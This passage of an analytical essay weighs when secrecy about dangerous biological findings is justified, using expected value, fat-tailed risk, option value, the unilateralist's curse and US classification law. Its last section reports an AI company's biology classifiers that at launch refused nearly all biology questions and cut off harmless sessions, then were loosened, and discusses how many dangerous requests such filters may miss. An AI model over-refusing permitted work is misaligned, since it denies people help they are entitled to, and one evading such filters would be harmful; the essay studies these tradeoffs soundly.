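Withholding a publication can lead just as predictably to a worse outcome, because with an exponent of 0.62 publishing would probably turn out well even when it increases expected deaths. The online essay *Expected Utility Maximization* accepts that maximizing expected utility can recommend options that will predictably turn out worse, but still defends the rule.

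Suppose that publishing adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of attack and that the exponent is 0.62. If the team counts every possible toll, publishing causes 69 expected deaths a year, and the team should withhold the method. Now suppose it ignores the largest tolls, those with a combined chance below one in a million a year. This excludes attacks that kill more than about 1.7 million people, so the expected deaths fall to about 3 a year, and the team should publish. With a threshold of one in a billion, the expected deaths are 62 a year, and it should withhold the method. The decision therefore depends on the threshold, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one in a million to one in a billion.

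In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) called the common version of this approach "fatally flawed" because it depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Any exact death toll, such as 2,345,678, is extremely unlikely, so a team that considered each exact toll separately could ignore attacks altogether. Combining the largest tolls, as in the example, avoids this problem and resembles a repair that Beckstead and Thomas suggested.

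Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, pointed out that people who exclude an unlikely event stop caring how unlikely it is and how bad it would be. They will also refuse any bet on it. A government that treated the chance of a pandemic-scale attack as zero would not pay one cent for a treatment useful only in such an attack.

### The price of every option

Beckstead and Thomas showed that every way of dealing with these cases has an unwelcome consequence. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket worth 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

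In their terms, a theory is reckless if it implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. It is timid if it implies that some trade in the series is not, because then a tiny loss of probability outweighs any possible increase in the reward. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They argued that timid theories give strange advice. For example, if the value of happy lives has an upper limit, and distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives to bring the universe near it, helping hundreds of millions of people on Earth would have almost no value. Reckless theories conflict with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and they prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

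Wilkinson thought fanaticism was the least bad option. He argued that people who reject it must let events in ancient Egypt affect their choices today, and must sometimes refuse to rank gambles in a way they know they would if they learned more. He also distrusted the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, citing an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise found that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse.

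That last principle fails if only the deaths of people now alive count as harm, since nothing is then worse than all of them dying. The devil's series also stops early. It starts at 50 deaths and multiplies by ten each time, so it reaches 5 billion after eight trades, when the probability is still above 99%. People can therefore reject fanaticism and still accept the limited version of the argument, in which a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone counts as 8,200 expected deaths a year. To reject that version too, they need a reason to ignore a one-in-a-million chance even when the stakes are not infinite or astronomical.

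### A thousand small risks

Ignoring a small risk can be a mistake because people may take it many times. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, a paper on the dispute over publishing bird flu research, discusses whether it is reasonable to ignore a low probability of misuse. It uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which nuclear engineers ignore one-in-a-million chances. If each reactor component has that chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each would cause a catastrophe about every ten days.

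Publications can add up in the same way. Suppose 1,000 methods each save 50 lives a year and each independently add 0.01% to the yearly chance of attack. The chance of at least one extra attack in a given year is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years, it is about 63%. The table uses the exponent of 0.62 and the threshold of one in a million.

| | One publication | All 1,000 together |
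|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of attack | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, counting every toll | 69 | 69,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, using the threshold | 3 | 62,000 |

The threshold allows each of the 1,000 publications on its own but rules them out as a group. Expected value gives the same answer whether they are judged separately or together. It doesn't always favour secrecy. With an exponent of 1.5, the 1,000 publications would cause about 300 expected deaths a year and save 50,000 lives.

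In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defended expected value by arguing that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. This gives a reason to count each small risk, and it is persuasive for ordinary risks, since good and bad luck tend to even out. But with a very fat tail, evening out may take far longer than anyone can wait. In the example, the 1,000 methods would save 5 million lives in a century, and there is only about a 5% chance that the extra attacks would kill more people than that. Publishing everything would therefore seem right in about 19 centuries out of 20, even though it loses 19,000 lives a year in expectation.

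### Maximin, precaution and risk aversion

Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If an attack that kills everyone is possible only when the team publishes, maximin forbids publication, even if the method would save a million lives a year. If such an attack is possible anyway, the worst outcome is the same for both options and the rule favors neither. The verdict depends entirely on whether the probability of such an attack without publication is exactly zero, which nobody can establish.

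Precautionary principles are more common in policy. Taleb and four co-authors proposed a narrow one in 2014. It requires anyone proposing an action that might cause ruin, meaning widespread, irreversible harm, to show that the action is safe. It leaves smaller, local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their reasoning resembles the case of the 1,000 publications, since a society that repeatedly accepts a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined and can't recover. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops, although Weitzman, who also took fat tails seriously, thought that technology much less worrying than climate change.

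The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong precautionary principles are paralysing. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids everything. In his view, such principles seem to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. But he supports special precautions against catastrophes, and limiting the principle to ruin, as Taleb and his co-authors did, answers much of his criticism.

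The precautionary principle gives less guidance when both options affect the chance of ruin. If a method that could enable a catastrophe would also prevent 0.5% of deaths in every epidemic, withholding it leaves people more exposed to the kind of catastrophe the principle is meant to prevent. The principle also leaves unclear who should have to prove safety. Journals normally publish sound results, so the person proposing a change may be the one who wants to suppress them.

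Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows caution in degrees. It gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In the form that Beckstead and Thomas present, the value of an option is

Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] × u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, P≥x is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and P>x is the probability of a better one. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 99% chance of no attack gets a weight of 0.99², or about 98%, which leaves about 2% for the attack instead of 1%. This function roughly doubles the weight of small chances of disaster, and so roughly halves the break-even probability.

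The table applies each rule to a publication that saves 50 lives a year and adds 0.01% a year to the chance of attack. The numbers in brackets are expected deaths a year, calculated under each rule.

| Rule | Average toll of 3,000 | Average toll of 690,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Publish (0.3) | Withhold (69) |
| Threshold of one in a million | Publish (0.2) | Publish (3) |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | Publish (0.6) | Withhold (138) |
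| Maximin, if the worst attack is possible anyway | No verdict | No verdict |
| Taleb's precautionary principle | Withhold | Withhold |

Doubling the weight of disasters matters much less than the choice of exponent, which changes the average toll 230-fold. Risk aversion could have an effect that large only if r(p) were about p^230. Someone that cautious would rather save 10 people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving 100. Risk weighting also doesn't prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas noted that unless utility has an upper limit, a large enough prize still justifies a gamble, however small the chance of winning.

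Risk aversion also increases the value of a defence. If r(p) = p², deaths in natural pandemics and deaths in attacks both count double, so the break-even point for a proportional defence stays at about 0.01% a year. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* offers another reason for caution, that security may be valuable in itself. It compares two worlds that are identical except that one is surrounded by meteors that could destroy it at any moment, though its inhabitants don't know this. The other world seems better, even if no meteor ever strikes. If so, a publication that adds a small risk does some harm even if no attack follows, and a vaccine does some good even if nobody ever needs it.

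A committee could reject all these rules and rely on the judgement of sensible people. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, a 2026 paper on research ethics, objects that such a committee couldn't explain why one judgement was right and another wrong, or show that it had decided for proper reasons. People's intuitions are also likely to be poor when a decision involves very small probabilities and very many people.

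### Unpredictable statistical lives

In practice, people often give remote catastrophes less weight than an expected-value calculation would. Parson reported, for example, that asteroids cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest impacts. In almost every year, asteroids kill no one.

In 2016 Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had estimated the risks of influenza research, published a paper with Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They distinguished predictable from unpredictable statistical lives, according to a summary by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A road-safety official can forecast fairly accurately how many people a dangerous junction will kill over several years, but not who they will be. For an unlikely catastrophe, the most probable number of deaths is zero, but the number could be huge. They argued that when the expected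 number of deaths is the same, society usually takes more care to protect the predictable lives.

Low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. People and institutions can also have rational incentives to act as if the risks were smaller than they are. For example, a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $1 trillion in damage, so it has little financial reason to care about most of that damage. Lipsitch and his co-authors described this as a form of market failure that regulation or other policies may need to correct.

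They found no ethical reason to treat the two kinds of lives differently. That seems right, and the usual arguments for caution support it. A risk-averse person should take more care to prevent 5,000 expected deaths that might all come at once than 5,000 that come steadily every year. Risk aversion therefore can't justify doing less to prevent the unpredictable deaths.

A better defence is that people can check whether a safer junction saves lives but may never learn whether a precaution against catastrophe worked. This is a good reason to distrust a speculative value of Δp, but not to give the deaths less weight once the estimate is sound. A very small probability can still rest on good evidence. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by tracking asteroids and counting old craters.

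Teaching people to calculate expected values may not change their priorities. In an experiment in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning the method, with practice trials and feedback. The training did not affect how highly they prioritised preventing extinction, so unfamiliarity with the method doesn't seem to be the main reason for their priorities. They may have had considered objections to expected value, or the training may have been too short to change a habit.

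Lipsitch and his co-authors also noted that lost lives that one decision-maker cannot predict may become predictable when society adds many decisions together. Each of the 1,000 publications carries a 0.01% risk of an attack per year, so its author will almost certainly never see an attack result from it. A funder that supports all 1,000 should expect about one extra attack every ten years.

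## Whether the reasoning justifies secrecy without end

Suppose the team in the invented example believes that the tail exponent is 0.62 and that publishing its method would add 0.01% a year to the chance of attack. Publishing would save 50 lives a year and cause 69 expected deaths, so the team keeps the method secret. A year later nothing has changed, so the team keeps it secret for another year.

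The general argument for waiting is that publishing could do enormous harm and can't be undone, whereas the team can release a withheld method at any time. This will still be true next year and every year after that, so by the same argument the team should keep waiting. A series of one-year delays therefore produces permanent secrecy without anyone having to decide on it.

The claim that publication is irreversible is largely right. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials reclassify information they have released only if, among other conditions, they can recover it "without bringing undue attention to the information". They could not realistically do that with a method that 5,000 laboratories have copied. But a forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, because an action's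 effects may fade on their own. If another team would have published the same method in three years, publishing it today makes little difference after that. Delay is also partly irreversible, since a later release can't save the people who died in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

The best support for the argument comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty gives people an extra reason to postpone an irreversible step. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated the model with a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows what the land will be worth in the second period until that period begins.

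Let P be the second-period benefit of preserving the land and D the benefit of developing it. The option value of waiting is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In the first term, the owner learns the benefits before picking the better use, while in the second the owner picks the use that looks better on average without this knowledge. The difference is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts works out at least as well on average as choosing before. Fisher noted that this holds even for someone with no aversion to risk.

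For the publication, suppose there is a 50% chance that the method adds no danger and a 50% chance that it causes 69 expected deaths a year, and that both the benefit and the danger would end 30 years from now. Publishing now saves an average of 15.5 lives a year, or 465 in total. If a one-year delay would reveal which case is true, the team could wait and publish only if the method is harmless. That gives a 50% chance of saving 50 lives a year for 29 years, or 725 lives on average. This is 260 more than publishing now. By the same calculation, the team should be willing to wait up to 11 years for a definite answer.

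A calculation that favours publishing today can therefore be wrong if it leaves out the possibility of waiting, but the same reasoning doesn't support waiting forever. Fisher stressed that postponement has value only because the decision-maker learns something from it. In the example, a year of delay that teaches the team nothing loses 15.5 expected lives, and once the team knows the method is harmless, each further year loses 50. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, adds that waiting is better than committing to preservation forever, as long as the owner might learn that development is the better use. Likewise, a team that commits to permanent secrecy gives up the option of publishing later, which is what made waiting attractive.

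It is also unclear how much the team would learn by waiting. According to *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. A team that keeps a method secret can still see whether other researchers are getting close to the same result and whether vaccines have improved. But it would learn almost nothing about the added risk from a few more years without an attack. Secrecy can also prevent the learning that would justify a delay, because some facts come to light only when outsiders examine the finding. The researchers who withheld a toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 were wrong about existing antitoxins, and nobody could show this until other laboratories had samples.

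### An argument that covers too much

Almost any biological finding could conceivably contribute to a disaster. Lewis and colleagues observed that even knowing how a common medicine works could help someone with bad intentions. If the mere possibility of enormous harm is a reason to wait, it is a reason to withhold most of biology. Von Neumann (1955) argued similarly in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the branches of technology were so intertwined that, in the long run, nobody could suppress the dangerous ones without ending all technological progress.

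Defenders of secrecy can reply that the argument applies only to findings that add more risk than the break-even probability. If a catastrophe kills 690,000 people on average, the break-even probability for a method that saves 50 lives a year is 0.007% a year, and very few papers add that much risk. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, advise students to be cautious about sharing hazardous ideas but also tell scientists not to panic about a project that is no easier to misuse than a typical thesis.

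This reply works, but it changes the argument. The reason for withholding a method now depends on a comparison of two numbers, and either may change by next year, so the team can't assume the reason will still apply then.

Governments have mostly put the burden of proof on those who want secrecy. Lewis and colleagues cite a US policy from 1985 that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. The 2009 order tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to. Lewis and colleagues favoured the opposite rule for biological hazards, because they thought uncertainty about these was usually a reason for caution. Both rules can be sensible, because they suit different kinds of information. Most government secrets could do only limited harm if released, and officials are often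 tempted to classify too much. But for a finding that might contribute to a pandemic, the uncertain possibility of catastrophe can account for most of the expected deaths.

### How long secrets last

Even a team that wanted permanent secrecy might not get it. Von Neumann estimated that secret and open science stay separate for perhaps five years. He drew this from experience with military research, where he thought a gain of a few years could be important. He argued that a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last, but rivals would have a strong incentive to break it because harmful techniques lie so close to useful ones. Only a worldwide authority could enforce the ban, and he thought such a powerful authority could exist only if countries had already solved the problems it was meant to address.

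Nuclear physics offers examples of both quick and slow rediscovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might cause an enormously powerful explosion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he vowed to tell no one, but guessed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments. In late 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out the technical details of the atomic bomb for themselves. They had spent the war working on radar, so they had no inside knowledge and no legal duty to keep quiet, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

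The design of the hydrogen bomb, which dates from the early 1950s, remained secret for much longer. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments are thought to have known it until the late 1970s, when the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it. So half a decade may be about right for rival governments with large laboratories but far too short for everyone else. If the most likely biological attackers are unskilled, the finding helps them only once it appears somewhere they can read it, not when another scientist rediscovers it and also keeps quiet.

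Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that ideas can be slow to emerge. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, although the biologist Thomas Huxley felt stupid for not having thought of it. They also cite a 1999 email in which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

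Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrated the harm of early disclosure with a hypothetical threat that accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If everyone would learn of the threat in ten years anyway, the world is exposed to it for 20 of the 30 years. Disclosing it today increases the exposure by 50%, to all 30 years, and so raises the total risk by 2.5%. They mistakenly called this 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk were 10%, early disclosure would raise it to 10.25%, which is still a large increase for a single disclosure.

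Rediscovery therefore means that secrecy can only delay the spread of a finding. That delay can still be useful, depending on how long it lasts and what people do in that time.

### Defenders who don't know

Secrecy could also cause enormous harm, as irreversible as the harm from publishing. If the method would have helped people make vaccines faster, withholding it leaves everyone worse protected in every epidemic, including the largest. If it were also a proportional defence that prevented 0.5% of epidemic deaths, it would save another 69 lives a year in the example, and the team should publish at once.

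A dispute from 2001 shows how hard it can be to tell whether defenders gain. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations found that a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone might defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise create something dangerous without realising it. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs, while others thought it was purely a danger. Lewis and colleagues considered the worst case so severe that the reasons for publishing would have to be stronger than in the toxin case.

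Bakerlee and Alexanian doubted that defenders usually need the details. A specific biological weakness may be much harder to fix than a software flaw, which programmers can often patch. The best responses to many threats are measures people should be taking anyway, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccines. When defenders do need the details, a team can share them with the few people who could develop a countermeasure. The team still has to choose those people, and vetting sometimes fails. Bakerlee and Alexanian gave the example of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union.

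These replies are strongest when a finding reveals one specific weakness. They are much weaker for a method that speeds up vaccine work in general, because thousands of laboratories could use it and nobody knows which will succeed.

### Judges in their own case

The people who keep a secret usually also decide whether it needs keeping, and they have other reasons to prefer silence. The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Scientists can have similar motives. Lewis and colleagues quote a warning from a commentary on the toxin case that it is unethical to hold back research competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

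People who keep a method secret rarely learn from experience when doing so was a mistake. If no attack happens, they can credit the secrecy, even though an attack was very unlikely anyway. If one does happen, they can cite it as proof of the danger. The people the method would have saved never complain, because they don't know it exists.

Outsiders are poorly placed to challenge secrecy. A member of the public can ask a US agency to review a classified document, but must describe it well enough for the agency to find it. If the document's existence is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. The Obama administration relied partly on insiders to raise challenges. Its order says that people with authorised access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge secrecy they think improper, and requires agencies to protect them from retaliation and review their challenges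 impartially.

People who keep a dangerous secret can fairly answer that a full public explanation of the danger would give the secret away. That justifies keeping their reasons from the public, but not from everyone outside the team.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far only one team has had the method. If several teams find it independently, each can publish without the others' consent, so the most optimistic team decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even when every team is careful, unbiased and wants what is best for the world.

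In their model, the true value of publishing is V, and each team's estimate of it is V plus a random error. Suppose V is −1, on a scale where the typical error is 1. Publishing is then harmful, but each team has a chance p of about 16% of overestimating its value enough to think it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N teams publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With four teams this is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

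A team can correct for this by asking what it should believe if every other team has decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when harmful and beneficial findings are equally common, a team should publish only if its own estimate is above 0.54 when there are two teams, or above 1 when there are four. Teams that can communicate might do better by voting. In simulations with five agents, majority voting came close to the best possible result. If communication isn't possible, each team could follow the rule of publishing only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

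Bakerlee and Alexanian noted that even if 24 people have kept an idea to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly. This favours restraint, but it also makes endless secrecy less realistic. If 25 people each have an independent 1% chance per year of revealing a secret, the chance that it survives for ten years is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one member of a group can block an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides. If releasing an old secret would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, and four officials each have a veto, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, people should correct for both errors. Someone who cites the curse as a reason to hold back a publication should therefore also want fewer vetoes over its eventual release.

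Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history may not support their principle, since many important advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They added that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries were perhaps too deferential for other reasons. A later online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this admission to argue that unilateral action has generally been beneficial. For hazards with a fat tail, a record of successes is weak evidence either way, because publishing can turn out well most of the time and still do more harm than good on average.

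### Working out a release date

If the danger of publishing declines over time, the team can estimate when to stop waiting. Suppose the added risk halves every h years as other researchers publish related work and attackers have less need of this particular method. After t years, publishing would add only Δp × 2^(−t/h) to the yearly chance of attack. The team should release the method when the expected deaths have fallen to the yearly benefit:

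Δp × 2^(−t/h) × E[H] = B

Solving for t gives

t = h × log₂(Δp × E[H] / B)

In the example, Δp × E[H] is 69 deaths a year and B is 50 lives, a ratio of 1.38. The base-2 logarithm of 1.38 is about 0.46, so if the added risk halves every five years, the wait is 5 × 0.46, or about 2.3 years.

| Expected deaths a year if published today | Wait if the risk halves every 5 years | Wait if it halves every 20 years | Wait if it never falls |
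|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 2.3 years | 9 years | Endless |
| 690 | 19 years | 76 years | Endless |
| 6,900 | 36 years | 142 years | Endless |
| 69,000 | 52 years | 209 years | Endless |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the harm, so with a five-year half-life, each tenfold increase in the harm adds about 17 years. Even if counting future generations made the harm a million times as large, the wait would be only about 100 years longer. An enormous possible harm can therefore justify a long period of secrecy, but its size alone can't justify keeping the information secret forever.

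Choosing the wrong publication date leads to many more deaths in some cases than in others. In the first row, publishing immediately leads to about 21 more deaths than waiting 2.3 years, while keeping the method secret for 20 years leads to about 550 more. In the second row, publishing immediately leads to about 3,700 more deaths than waiting 19 years.

The wait becomes endless if the risk stops falling too soon. Suppose the risk in the second row levels off at a tenth of its original value, perhaps because some attackers would never find the method unless this team published it. Publishing would then always cause at least 69 expected deaths a year, so there would never be a good time to publish. The same can happen if the team is unsure whether the risk will fall. If it gives a 90% chance that the risk halves every five years and a 10% chance that it never falls, its average estimate also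 stays above 69 deaths a year. The team would then keep the method secret forever, while believing that it should probably publish after 19 years. It can avoid this only by checking over the years whether the risk is falling.

The wait is also endless if the benefit declines as fast as the risk. If both halve every five years, the harm stays at 1.38 times the benefit. Both decline together when the main prospect is that another team will openly publish the same method, since that would supply the benefit as well as the danger. Secrecy is then the right choice until someone else publishes, but in the first row even permanent secrecy would avoid a net total of only about 137 deaths. If the benefit instead halves every ten years and the risk every five, the team should release the method after 4.6 years.

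The calculation gives a release date only if the danger of release fades faster than the benefit. This could happen if attackers become able to piece together the harmful part from other papers while most laboratories still lack the full method. It could also happen if better vaccines or surveillance make attacks less deadly.

A proportional defence limits how long secrecy can be justified. Suppose publication adds 0.1% a year to the chance of attack, and its defensive value offsets 0.01%. Once the added risk falls below a tenth of its original level, the defence alone outweighs it, whatever the average toll. If the added risk halves every five years, this takes about 17 years. A fatter tail can justify delaying release up to that limit, but no longer.

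### What the law allows

The US government has rejected endless secrecy in principle. Its 2009 order on classified information states that "no information may remain classified indefinitely". When officials classify something, they must normally set a date or event that will end the secrecy. Later limits apply to records of permanent historical value.

| Age of the record | What the order requires |
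|---|---|
| 10 years | Normal end of secrecy if officials can't set an earlier date, though they may choose up to 25 years |
| 25 years | Automatic release, even if nobody has reviewed the record, unless it falls under one of nine exemptions |
| 50 years | Release of most exempted records, but not those that reveal human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction |
| 75 years | Release of the rest, unless an agency proposes a further exemption and an interagency panel approves it |

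At 25 years, one exemption covers information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. At 50 years, the exemption narrows to key design concepts. The order bans indefinite secrecy but sets no final limit after 75 years, so a weapon design could remain secret for as long as agencies keep making the case for it and the panel keeps agreeing.

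Calculating a release date supports treating weapon designs differently. Publishing a weapon design would save few lives, if any, so B is close to zero and the wait is very long even if the danger declines. But this exemption is hard to extend to biology, where Lewis and colleagues found no clear way to separate information that is useful only for harm from other information.

Nuclear information comes under a stricter system. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes these acts as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. They created a category called "restricted data", which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their essential materials. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private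 citizen works it out. It has no expiry date and stays secret until officials decide that publishing it would not create an undue risk.

The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 are the closest thing in US law to secrecy without end, and they have not always worked. In 1979 the government used the Act to obtain a court order blocking *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

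Neither system covers much biology. The 2009 order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and it forbids officials to classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. The limits on endless secrecy apply to governments, but scientists, journals and companies often decide what to keep secret. If a university team keeps its own method secret, no law makes it set an end date, give a reason or review the decision.

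### Expiry dates, countermeasures and outside review

A team could set its own limits on secrecy. The simplest is an expiry date, after which it publishes unless someone makes a new case for waiting. This keeps one-year delays from repeating by default. The date will usually be wrong. In the first row of the release-date table, with a five-year half-life, a five-year expiry leads to about 22 more deaths than the ideal date, and a 20-year expiry leads to about 550 more. In the second row, the five-year expiry leads to about 1,400 more deaths and the 20-year expiry to about 4 more. A team that thinks the two cases are equally likely should prefer 20 years to five if it can't change the date later. It would do better with a five-year expiry that it can renew.

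The end of a restriction can be tied to an event just as well as to a date. Scientists withheld some of their research during the Second World War, and in February 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, Harold Urey and others signed a statement asking for its release. According to APS News (2024), they named no specific results but argued that "there is much that can be disclosed at the present time". Similarly, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause certain genetic experiments until scientists could meet to discuss the experiments' safety. The pause ended with a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

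For a biological hazard, an obvious event to wait for is a countermeasure, because publication is much less dangerous once doctors can treat or prevent the disease. In the toxin case, however, the journal agreed to leave out the sequence because no antitoxin for the new toxin existed, and the secrecy then made one harder to develop. A team that uses this rule should therefore give the details to several capable laboratories from the start, and set a date to reconsider the secrecy if they make no progress. It also needs to decide what counts as a countermeasure, because a drug that exists only in a few laboratories protects hardly anyone.

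Outside review addresses the problem of people judging their own secrets. In the US system, an agency that wants to keep a record secret beyond 25 years must explain why to the interagency panel. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that the record becomes public unless the panel approves the exemption. The agency must also propose a fixed date for future release and update its guidance at least every five years. The panel's members are outside the agency but inside the government, so they may share its caution. A panel for biology could include vaccine developers and public health officials, who would notice the harm of withholding a useful method. But each added reviewer might also reveal the secret.

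| Rule | What ends the secrecy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Time, unless someone renews it | The date may be far too early or too late |
| Countermeasure | A working defence | Secrecy may prevent anyone from developing it |
| Outside review | A decision by people who don't own the secret | More people know it, and they may be too cautious |

Because the rules have different weaknesses, a team could sensibly combine them. It might withhold the method for five years, share it meanwhile with laboratories working on defences, and let an outside panel renew the secrecy only by majority vote, so that no single member has a veto. The US order limits vetoes with a deadline. When a record affects several agencies, the national declassification centre refers it to each of them, and an agency that doesn't give a final answer within a year loses its right to object.

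## A present case: biology safeguards on AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change what the model answers from one week to the next. It can't recall answers already given, just as a team can't take back a method it has published, but it can start with tight restrictions and loosen them as it learns more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

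### From nearly all biology to research only

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. When a classifier detected biology, an older and less capable Claude model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting to build a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic.

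This is a reasonable use of the option to wait. Users got worse answers about biology for some weeks because of the restriction, and Anthropic used that time to work out which questions it could safely allow.

Some users found the safeguards too strict. Vals AI, which tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, described the blocking as a running joke and noted reports that harmless requests had stopped sessions mid-task. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

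In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 would now usually answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, but would still pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Researchers who had complained about blocked professional work gained much less from the change than patients and students did.

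Anthropic did not publish the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier lets through. It said only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

An invented example shows when this figure matters. Suppose that answering everyday biology questions saves 200 lives a year, that the same model with no classifier would add 0.2% to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and that the old classifier stopped every dangerous request. If the new one lets through a fraction m of the danger, it adds m × 0.2% a year. The August change then breaks even when

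m = 200 / (0.002 × E[H])

If the average attack kills 690,000 people, the change is worthwhile only if the classifier misses less than about 14%. Missing 5% leads to 69 expected deaths a year, which makes the change well worthwhile, but missing 20% leads to 276, which does not. If the average attack kills 16,000, the change is worthwhile even if the classifier misses everything. The miss rate, which Anthropic doesn't give, could therefore change the conclusion for someone who believes in a fat tail, but it hardly matters otherwise.

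The example also assumes the weaker model gives an attacker no help, which exaggerates the danger of opening Fable 5. An attacker diverted from Fable 5 still gets an answer from Opus 5. As the fallback model improves, diverting attackers to it prevents less harm.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Two tests from 2026 measured refusals across the industry, and at first sight they disagree about how much legitimate work suffers.

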